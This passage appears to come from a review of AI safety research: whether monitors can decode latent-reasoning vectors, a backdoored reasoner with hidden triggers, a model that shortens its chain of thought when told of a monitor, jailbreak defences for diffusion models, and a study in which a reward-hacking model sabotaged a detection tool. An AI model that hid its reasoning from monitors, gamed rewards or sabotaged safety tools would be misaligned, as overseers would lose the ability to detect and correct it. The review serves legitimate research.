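In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, and in CODI it is a small trained network. After a fixed number of these steps, usually six, the model goes back to producing tokens and gives its answer.

Coconut and CODI learn in different ways. Suppose the question is how long a woman spends in total on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut first learns to write all the steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Its training then replaces one written step at a time with a vector, until only the answer is left in words. CODI trains one network both as a teacher that writes out the steps and as a student that uses vectors instead. Training pushes the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's.

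Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained versions of CODI and Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, a small transformer. On school arithmetic problems, a model that wrote out its reasoning solved 59.4%, using about 30 tokens per problem. CODI solved 56.0% with about 13 tokens and vectors combined, and Coconut solved 35.7% with about 10. A model that used no reasoning solved 30.1%. CODI therefore kept most of the accuracy gained from written reasoning at less than half the length.

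### Do the models need their hidden steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five vectors and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did after all six. On arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its vectors to reach that answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models rarely needed any, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their written steps.

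The result was surprising because Coconut's developers had reported strong scores on these puzzles and suggested that its vectors explore several paths at once. To find the source of these scores, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning through vectors. Coconut did no better on the puzzles with its vectors than without them, and CODI's scores with and without vectors were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The advantage over models that answer immediately seems to come from training on worked solutions.

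Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested the supposed signs of search. On a puzzle that requires moving through a graph, Coconut gives more and more probability to the correct next node as its vectors accumulate. A control model with the same training stages showed the same pattern, even though it used fixed, learned "pause" tokens in place of the vectors, so nothing passed from its last layer back to its first. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages showed the opposite pattern. The pattern therefore depends on the training stages and is not evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search.

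Arithmetic gave a similar result. When researchers use the logit lens to convert CODI's vectors into tokens, they often find the problem's intermediate results, which looks like scratch work. But the control with pause tokens matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI did. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without their hidden steps. All the models were built on GPT-2 Small.

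| Model | Arithmetic, with hidden steps | Arithmetic, without | Graph puzzles, with hidden steps | Graph puzzles, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Control with pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

The control had more readable steps than CODI but lost only 5 points without them, while CODI lost 16. How easily people can decode a hidden step is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

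Removing a step can also understate its influence, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each vector to which the answer was most sensitive, then removed or exaggerated them. On the graph puzzles, removing them made no difference, but strongly exaggerating them changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than exaggerating random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of its hidden steps is a matter of degree. But they exaggerated the directions by a factor of up to 100, which is far outside normal operation, so the result shows that these directions can affect the answer, not that they usually do.

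### Can people decode the hidden steps?

For arithmetic, where the vectors matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover whole solutions by searching the ten most probable tokens for each vector for a known correct solution. For the crossword problem, the top tokens from Coconut's vectors included 30, then 40, then 70. When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the search found a complete solution 65% of the time, or 93% if numbers in the question also counted. For the other three models, the rates were only 8% to 17%, or 65% to 71% with the question's numbers. When the search looked for solutions taken from other problems, it found them in 2% to 8% of cases, so it did not simply find any solution it looked for.

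A second method works without a known solution. The researchers guess which calculation a vector represents, change a number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes as it should. If a vector seems to represent 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn the 30 into 40. When they required every step to pass all three such tests, they recovered a complete solution for 67% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to the billion-parameter Llama lowered its rate of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's rate changed by no more than 8. Coconut's result is discouraging, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

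This second method is better evidence than a plain readout because it shows that the vector follows the calculation, but it does not show that the answer depends on the vector. It also recovered far fewer solutions when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs an explanation. A failed recovery could, however, serve as a warning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the favourable results may come from the training, since both Coconut and CODI learned to imitate written solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning during its original training might be much harder to decode.

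### Can monitors catch bad reasoning in vectors?

Overseers worry more about harmful intentions than about arithmetic. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) introduced MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social scenarios for testing whether people can detect misaligned reasoning in vectors. The paper took the scenarios from an existing collection of moral stories and had GPT-4o write two five-step chains of thought for each. One chain considers the relevant norm and ends in the moral action, while the other considers deception and harmful options but may end in the moral action or the immoral one.

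Ramjee then trained a latent reasoner with two hidden triggers. The first makes it reason immorally, and the second lets that reasoning affect what it does. With only the first, the model reasons immorally in its vectors but still gives a harmless answer, so a monitor that reads only the answer would miss the immoral reasoning. Linear probes could detect this state with high accuracy, and the signal was in the early vectors. Ramjee therefore suggests that monitors focus on the start of the reasoning.

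The probes learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, and were then tested on distinguishing prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with neither. The first trigger is the difference in both comparisons, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting the trigger instead of the immoral reasoning. As with the Alice and Bob models, an obvious trigger makes the test easier than the real problem.

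*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares written and latent reasoning directly. Some prompts included a hint, such as a user's statement of what they think the answer is. The researchers counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitor had to detect this reliance from only the run that included the hint. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 1B in four forms: without reasoning, with written reasoning, with CODI, and with SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI with a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into a written step. They also trained the models to exploit hints, because some models otherwise gained nothing from them.

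In arithmetic, the written reasoning often showed that the model had relied on the hint. Its last calculation contradicted its answer in 79% of cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 4% where it did not. In everyday question answering, the written reasons did not mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 7% where it did not. Many arguments can support an everyday answer, so the model could produce a plausible one for whatever the hint suggested.

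A probe on the activations at the answer was the best monitor for most tasks and models. On familiar everyday questions, its AUROC averaged about 0.91 for CODI and 0.81 for the model with written reasoning. On arithmetic, a language model trained to read the decoded vectors did about as well as one trained to read the written steps. SIM-CoT's special decoder did not help, and on everyday questions it kept producing the same uninformative text. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is in words.

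That conclusion is less secure when the questions change. On a new set of everyday questions, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.17 to 0.74 for CODI and by 0.25 to 0.53 for SIM-CoT, where 0.5 is chance. For written reasoning, it fell by only 0.05 to 0.76. On new arithmetic problems, it changed little for any of the models. Deployed models constantly get new kinds of question, so the drop on everyday questions matters more for oversight than the good results on familiar ones.

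### Would vectors be more trustworthy than unfaithful text?

Losing the text might matter less than it seems. A chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer or give a false one, as the everyday questions show. Training may also encourage a model to write reasoning that looks good. A latent reasoner's vectors are part of the calculation, and training doesn't reward them for looking convincing. If researchers can decode the vectors, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe often could, they might be a better record than the text.

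But this argument assumes that researchers can find the parts that affect the answer. Aswal and colleagues point out that a vector, like a written explanation, can contain readable information that has no effect on the answer. Latent reasoners therefore also have the problem of misleading explanations, and they produce no reasoning text for people to inspect.

Another advantage of text over probes is that people can read it without knowing in advance what they are looking for. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, a language model with no special training read the written reasoning on new arithmetic problems and reached an AUROC of 0.87, close to the trained probe's 0.91. For the latent models, every method that beat a crude check of whether the answer matched the hint needed labelled examples of reliance on hints, and a developer cannot collect labelled examples of misbehaviour that nobody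 has thought of.

The models in these experiments are also small. Apart from Ramjee's, they have at most about a billion parameters, and most use six hidden steps. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so six hidden steps plus the pass that produces the answer amount to roughly 84 layers in sequence. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, so the hidden computation in these latent reasoners is no longer than what a large ordinary transformer does for a single token. The results are encouraging for short arithmetic in small models, but they provide very little evidence about a large model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. Losing readable text would seriously weaken oversight of such a model, and no study has yet demonstrated an adequate replacement.

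### GPT-6 Astra still writes, but reveals less

Written reasoning can also become less useful for oversight while a model continues to use it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to the card as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI tested the model both with and without an incentive to evade the monitor.

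Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, in one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls this an improvement. It is more likely a problem for oversight, because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep things out of it.

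The cause remains unclear. Forkast states that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it repeats layers before producing a token. Sheffield and colleagues say only that some reporting suggests a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

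Even a threefold increase would be far smaller than the thousandfold increase of a long latent reasoner. Astra is therefore some evidence that monitoring can weaken considerably without a complete move to vectors, but not that it weakened without any change of architecture. Extra depth could let the model leave steps out of its text, but it would not by itself explain why mentioning a monitor makes the text shorter. That seems more like something the model learned in training.

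OpenAI has responded by extending its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This lets the company check what the model does as well as what it writes, so it can see an action such as deleting a file even if the model didn't explain it. However, a monitor that watches actions may intervene later than one that can read the model's plan.

### Redwood's reporting proposal

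A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things.

- **Report on architecture.** Companies would regularly publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification. They would also say whether their agents exchange vectors or store them in shared memories.
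- **Share evidence about monitoring.** Companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitoring, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own tests, for instance every six months.
- **Publish a policy.** Companies would explain which architectures they think could hide more reasoning, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how they would weigh performance against monitoring.

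The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research argues that outsiders need to learn about a new architecture before a company commits to it, and that the company loses less by stopping early. The verifiers could do their work without seeing the design itself, by interviewing employees and offering them a confidential way to report false claims.

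For the stress tests, a company would give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measure how often the model completes the harmful task without a monitor noticing. In the easiest version, the company only asks the model to avoid detection. In harder versions, it improves the prompt or trains the model to hide its reasoning. Without this training, a model might deliberately perform badly on the test.

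The proposal would have helped in Astra's case. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 does not show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a verified depth figure for each model would. Those figures would not show whether depth caused the decline, so the proposal also calls for experiments across architectures and training methods.

Measuring depth can also miss communication between agents. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their attention memory (the vectors a transformer keeps for earlier tokens) while increasing depth only slightly. If the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had exchanged vectors instead of words, the investigators would have had to decode the messages before reading them.

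## Does training from human feedback carry over to new kinds of model?

Besides monitoring models, developers train them to behave well. For chat models, the main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose best-known successes are autoregressive chatbots. Most of the procedure works on any model that produces text, but one part needs the probability that the model assigns to a response, which autoregressive models compute exactly and diffusion models do not.

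### RLHF step by step

RLHF usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate good example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. For example, if the prompt asks for comments on a flawed business plan, one answer may point out the flaw while the other praises the plan, and the rater picks the candid one. Developers collect many thousands of such comparisons.

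They then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score r. The usual rule for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the candid answer scores 2.0 and the flattering one 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a rater picks the candid answer is 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's actual choice. This quantity is 0.20 if the rater picked the candid answer and 1.70 if the rater picked the flattering one, so surprising choices change the scores most. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores.

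In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × D(new model, original model),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the price of moving. Suppose the two answers are the only possible ones, the original model gives the candid answer 20% of the time, and β is 1.

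| Share of candid answers | Average reward | Distance D | Reward minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original model) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 53% | 1.29 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

The best share is 53%. It would be 83% with β at 0.5 and 25% with β at 5. Developers accept this restraint because the reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become less reliable as responses differ more from those in its training data. Without the penalty, training could produce strange responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

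Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with the loss

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where w is the preferred response, l is the other one, π and π₀ are their probabilities under the new and original models, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

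### Where the architecture matters

Human raters and reward models use only the finished text, so their judgments don't depend on how a model produced it. A company could reuse its comparisons, and even its reward model, when it replaces an autoregressive chatbot with a diffusion one, though the reward model might be less accurate if the new chatbot makes unfamiliar mistakes. The difficulty is in making a response more or less likely during training, because the usual algorithms require its current probability.

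An autoregressive model's probability for a response is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. One pass through the network computes all three token probabilities.

A diffusion model can reach the same text by many routes. Take the two-token response "not safe", filled in one token at a time. Suppose the model fills the left position first 70% of the time, giving "not" a probability of 0.5 and then "safe" 0.4. Otherwise it starts on the right, giving "safe" 0.2 and then "not" 0.6. The probability of the response is the sum over both routes:

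0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.176.

Two tokens have two possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800 and a hundred have about 10^158. Nobody can add up that many orders, so developers have to estimate the total.

### Estimating the probability of a response

The common estimate reuses the model's original training task. A program hides a random share of the response's tokens, adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the correct ones, and scales the sum to account for how many it hid. The average over all possible maskings is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the log of the true probability under random filling.

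In the example, the left-first route gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the right-first route gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If both orders were equally likely, the true probability would be their mean, 0.16. The bound averages the logarithms instead, which corresponds to √(0.20 × 0.12), or about 0.155. Neither number equals 0.176, because the model's order is not random when it generates text. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *GDSD* that these two gaps, one from averaging logarithms and the other from assuming a random order, bias training and can make it collapse.

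A program can try only a few maskings per response, so the estimate is also noisy. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted DPO to LLaDA-8B with a method called VRPO, which focuses on reducing this noise. VRPO uses eight maskings per response, each hiding a different share of the text, and applies the same maskings to the new model and the original. DPO uses only the difference between the two models' estimates, so if a masking hides the hardest words, both estimates fall and most of the error cancels. With four maskings, the variance of the preference score was 2.2 when the models shared them and 2,183.7 when each model had its own.

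After the model was trained on 350,000 comparisons, its score on a test of following instructions rose from 62.2 to 66.2, and its score on school maths rose from 78.6 to 83.3. On MTBench, a conversation test, it gained only 0.1. Eight maskings take about eight times as much computation as one, although Zhu and colleagues put the total below 0.5% of the computation used in the original training. Lower variance did not always produce a better model. Separate maskings increased the variance about a thousandfold but lowered the maths score by less than a point.

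The lower bound causes another problem when training has to discourage a response. Raising the bound far enough forces the true probability up, but lowering it need not bring the probability down. *SPG* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to learning from negative feedback, and therefore uses an upper bound for responses that training should make less likely. This matters for safety because much of safety training consists of discouraging certain responses.

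Other methods avoid the bound. In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) record the order in which the model filled positions and treat that order as part of its behaviour. Training can then reward a good order as well as good words. Their version of LLaDA solved 87.1% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 84.8% for a similar method that ignores the order. Tang and colleagues raise or lower the model's predictions for hidden tokens according to how good the finished response was, then train the model to match the adjusted predictions. This doesn't require the probability of the whole response. Their largest gain in accuracy over methods that use the bound was 19.6%, on planning tasks with Dream-7B.

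The computation required had limited most of this work to small experiments. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a larger scale, using a likelihood bound computed block by block. RLHF can therefore be run on diffusion models and improves them. But many of these experiments rewarded correct answers to maths, coding or planning problems, which a program can check. This is good evidence that the optimisation carries over, but only weak evidence that training against harmful behaviour does too.

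### Safety training a few tokens deep

Even in autoregressive models, safety training changes less than it appears to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. They tested two pairs of models on 330 harmful instructions. Each pair had a base model without safety training and a chat model with it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

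They then made the base models start their answers with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions with no required opening, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has only learned to continue text already continues a refusal once it has started one, so safety training can get nearly all of its effect by changing the opening words.

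To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat model's and base model's predictions at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

Both stages of training encourage this. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on responses it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, the effect of safety training reached further into the response and the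 model became more robust.

Later work supports this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preferences in stages, and its measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the text gets longer, mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So information about whether a response is harmful is present deep into the text, but ordinary safety training makes little use of it.

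A diffusion model need not fill in the first token of the text first, so "shallow" could refer to a token's position in the text or to when the model fills it in. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the divergence test on LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, following the order in which the models filled in tokens. The effect of safety training was strong in the earliest steps and then faded quickly, whether the models filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random. Safety training carried over from autoregressive models therefore leaves diffusion models easier to push into harmful output than their refusals of plain requests suggest.

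### MOSA trains the middle of the response

Two groups redesigned safety training for diffusion models. One of them, Xie, Song and Luo (2026), concluded in *Where to Start Alignment?* from tests on LLaDA-8B that the middle tokens of a response affect whether the whole response is harmful more than the opening tokens do. They also found that outsiders have much less influence over the middle than over the opening. Their method, Middle-tOken Safety Alignment (MOSA), applies safety training to the 20th to 60th tokens of a response.

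At each training step, the program takes a harmful question, a prewritten refusal and a harmful continuation. It tries the refusal and the continuation at each position in the window, finds where the model gives each one the highest probability, and uses the difference between those two log-probabilities as the reward. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. The refusals end with an end-of-text token, so even if the opening goes wrong, the response should stop soon afterwards.

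Xie and colleagues tested MOSA against eight published methods for getting round safety training. On one set of harmful questions, these methods succeeded on average 73% of the time against the original LLaDA, 30% against a control model given the same training aimed at the opening tokens, and 6.8% against MOSA. The control separates the benefit of targeting the middle tokens from the benefit of more safety training. MOSA was less effective when a request disguised its purpose, which the researchers attribute to a lack of such examples in the training data.

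Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes with two A100 graphics processors. The model's scores fell from 69.8 to 68.3 in maths, from 66.4 to 65.9 in general knowledge and from 32.8 to 30.4 in coding. None of these benchmarks measures whether the model began refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### A2D trains a stop signal everywhere

A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) trains the model to stop harmful answers at every stage of generation, rather than in a chosen window. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and teaches the model to fill every gap with the end-of-text token. In harmless answers, the model learns to restore the original words as usual. The hidden share varies from almost none to almost all, so the model practises stopping at every stage. The change fits easily into diffusion training, which already consists of filling gaps. An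 autoregressive model could also learn to stop early, but not to reject a gap because of the text that comes after it.

Jeung and colleagues compared A2D with three more conventional methods on three diffusion models. The table gives the average success rate of five ways of trying to get harmful output from the models.

| Added training | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
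| Examples of refusals | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Examples of safe, helpful answers | 59.3% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Safety comparisons, using VRPO | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

The first row shows that the general preference training behind LLaDA 1.5 hardly made it safer than LLaDA. When the same algorithm used comparisons about safety, LLaDA's rate fell by almost two-thirds. The comparisons therefore have to cover the behaviour in question, even when the algorithm works on the new architecture. A2D's 6.8% for LLaDA equals MOSA's average, but the two groups used different questions, methods and judges, so the figures do not show that the defences are equally good.

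A2D lowered LLaDA's average score on general knowledge and reasoning from 66.6 to 66.2 and its maths score from 41.4 to 40.6, but raised its coding score from 32.6 to 35.0. With A2D, LLaDA refused none of the prompts in a test made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On 70 longer prompts of that kind, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. The order in which LLaDA filled positions still made some difference. In one test, attacks on LLaDA with A2D succeeded 8.8% of the time when it filled positions from right to left and 22.5% of the time when it filled them from left to right.

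As a by-product of the training, the probability of the end-of-text token rises when the text becomes harmful, so a developer can monitor it during generation. If the model stops whenever this probability exceeds 0.9 at the first open position in the first step, it refuses harmful prompts six times as fast and wrongly refuses 1.6% of harmless ones.

### Early steps and middle positions

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree with MOSA in *DiffuGuard*, where they found that the earliest steps of generation determine whether a response is safe. They had LLaDA generate responses in 64 steps and forced the first position to read "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The earlier they did this, the fewer responses were harmful, since every later step has to fit around the tokens the model has already fixed. They reported a difference of about 22.6% between early and mid-stage insertion.

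The two findings are mostly compatible, because one is about when the model fills in a token and the other is about the token's position in the text. A diffusion model makes a prediction for every unfilled position at every step, so it can fill in the 30th token before the 10th. MOSA uses this flexibility. Xie and colleagues report that when a response starts badly, the refusal appears in the middle of the response within the next few steps, while most of the text is still unfilled.

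The "middle" is also not very late. LLaDA tends to fill text from left to right, although its design doesn't require it to. If it writes 128 tokens in 32 steps, strictly in that order, it fills four per step and goes from token 20 to token 60 between steps 5 and 15, still in the first half.

The two groups still differ over how much the opening matters. Li and colleagues kept the position fixed and varied the step, while Xie and colleagues varied the position. Neither experiment can show whether a refusal in the middle works better than one at the start when both appear at the same step. A2D does not depend on the answer, because it trains the model at random positions and stages.

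DiffuGuard needs no training. At each step, a diffusion model normally keeps the predictions it is most confident about, so it can discard a refusal it is slightly less confident about. DiffuGuard adds randomness to this choice and reduces it steadily to zero by the last step. It also compares the first block of text with the model's internal response to the bare request. If they differ too much, it masks part of the block and has the model fill it in again.

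On average across four models and six tests, DiffuGuard reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper's abstract reports 14.7%, but that result also required a prompt reminding the model to be safe, which alone reduced the average to about 33%. DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's maths score from 74.7% to 71.7% and had a negligible effect on speed. It appears to be weaker than defences that involve training the model, but a company can add it to a model it cannot retrain.

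### From chat to agents

Safety training can also fail to carry over when the network stays the same and only its use changes. In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to reason about malicious goals and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of cases.

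The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A company that tested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers made the cheating more likely by describing it to the model and choosing tasks that allowed it, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal development. It is stronger evidence about RLHF, because the same network received the safety training and then behaved differently in the two settings. Qi and colleagues found that training changed only the opening of a response, and in this study it changed behavior in only one kind of situation. In both cases, training corrected the model's behavior in the examples that received feedback but left much of its other behavior unchanged.

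A wider range of safety training prompts reduced the problem, much as training on a few levels with a moved coin helped the CoinRun agent. Preventing the cheating also worked. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not lead to wider misbehaviour when the user had a legitimate reason to ask for the code.

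Extending human feedback to agents takes more work than extending it to new chat topics. A rater can compare two paragraphs in a minute, but two attempts at a programming task may each contain hundreds of commands, with a harmful one somewhere in the middle. Developers often use automatic tests instead, which are quick to run and consistent, but a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task as intended.

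### When people cannot judge the output

Feedback carries no information about differences that raters cannot see. If two proofs look equally good to them and they choose at random, the Bradley-Terry model learns a reward difference of zero, even if one proof is wrong. The result is worse if errors make an answer more persuasive. Suppose 70% of raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and more comparisons would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Sycophancy arises in the same way when raters prefer answers that agree with them.

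This limit applies to any architecture, but new systems may reach it sooner if fewer people can check their work. Developers can have raters judge results instead of arguments, for example by running a program or building a prototype. They can also ask a second model to point out flaws, since it is often easier to confirm an error than to find one. Neither method always works, because some results take years to appear and a second model with similar training may miss the same flaws.

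Human feedback can train a model that has never learned from human text. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot's network had no language training, and nobody wrote a formula for a backflip. But a backflip is easy to recognise and looks much the same each time, while the rule "do not deceive people" covers countless situations that look very different from one another. A language model has already been trained on many descriptions of deception, so a modest number of comparisons may be enough to pick out the concept the raters have in mind. A system trained only on games, sensor readings or simulations would have to learn the concept from the comparisons themselves.

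The distance penalty would also be much less useful. In a chat model, the original model was trained to imitate human writing, so staying close to it keeps the new model's responses broadly like things people might write. In a system that never learned from people, the penalty would only preserve the system's earlier behavior, and developers would need some other reason to think that behavior was safe.

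## Would safety work on language models help with a very different kind of AI?

Some researchers expect the first AI able to take power from people will not be a language model. It might learn mainly by acting in the world, plan with a learned simulation of its surroundings, or keep changing its weights while people use it. Nobody has built such a system, so we have only indirect evidence on whether today's safety work would help with it.

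In this dispute, "language model" means any system that developers first train on large amounts of data, including text, and then adjust with further examples or reinforcement learning. Chatbots built on Mamba or diffusion fit that definition, so the experiments on them tested only a modest change.

### Direct and indirect transfer

Safety research on language models could help directly, if people can apply its methods to the new AI, or indirectly, if well-behaved language models help people train and monitor the new AI. Supporters of both ideas usually assume that the new AI is at least as capable as today's models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things.

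Behavioural tests are the easiest method to reuse, because the tester needs access only to an AI's inputs and actions. For example, a tester might leave a password where an agent can find it and watch whether the agent uses it without permission. This test is the same whatever kind of network chooses the action. Much of the software used to run such tests could also stay the same, including AI agents that question another model to find bad behaviour.

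Sparse decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), may also carry over to a different kind of AI. A general-purpose AI needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, whatever its architecture, so its activity should break down into a few active parts. The method might also transfer because different networks may learn similar representations, though the evidence only partly supports this hypothesis.

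Some improvements to SAEs fix problems that have nothing to do with transformers. Suppose a feature's true strength is 3, and training chooses a coefficient c to minimise

(3 − c)² + λc,

where the second term is the penalty that keeps features sparse. The best c is 3 − λ/2, so with λ at 1 the SAE reports 2.5. Researchers call this error shrinkage, and it comes from the penalty, not from the network under study. A newer design called JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which should reduce shrinkage on any network.

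Researchers could also repeat their experiments on the new AI. For example, they could train it to have a hidden goal and see whether other teams can discover it. They could also repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of cheating on programming tests, perhaps with the same tasks. The results might differ, but researchers would already know which questions to ask. AI coding assistants could do much of this work, which might shorten the roughly five-year lag between new paradigms and safety research on them.

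Supporters accept that research on written reasoning would transfer poorly to an AI that does not reason in words. They also accept the more basic problem that a different AI may generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about the new system. The gridworld test for interruption has already produced one misleading score. Rerunning an old test takes little effort, but someone has to check again that its score predicts behaviour.

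Safety work on language models could help indirectly with a very different kind of AI if language models write much of its code and design many of the experiments used to develop it. A language model with harmful aims could sabotage that work. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model sometimes tried to sabotage a safety tool, which gives this concern some support. Besides having good aims, the models would have to try hard on problems whose answers people cannot easily check, and admit when they had failed.

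People could also use trusted language models to monitor the new AI. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt said that basic methods for supervising stronger models with weaker ones had worked better than he expected, but that much would stop working once models became far superhuman.

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that a system can behave badly even when all its parts behave well. Its example is a spying campaign in which attackers divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and gave them to Anthropic's Claude without revealing the purpose. A harmful AI of a new kind could hand out tasks in the same way. The essay adds that the system coordinating such a plan needs to see more of it, so a well-behaved language model in that role might notice and refuse.

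Helpful language models would speed up both the development of the new AI and the work of making it safe. If both go twice as fast, researchers get the same amount of safety work done before the new AI arrives, only in half the time. Language models therefore help safety most if developers use them mainly for safety work or slow down when they reach a dangerous stage.

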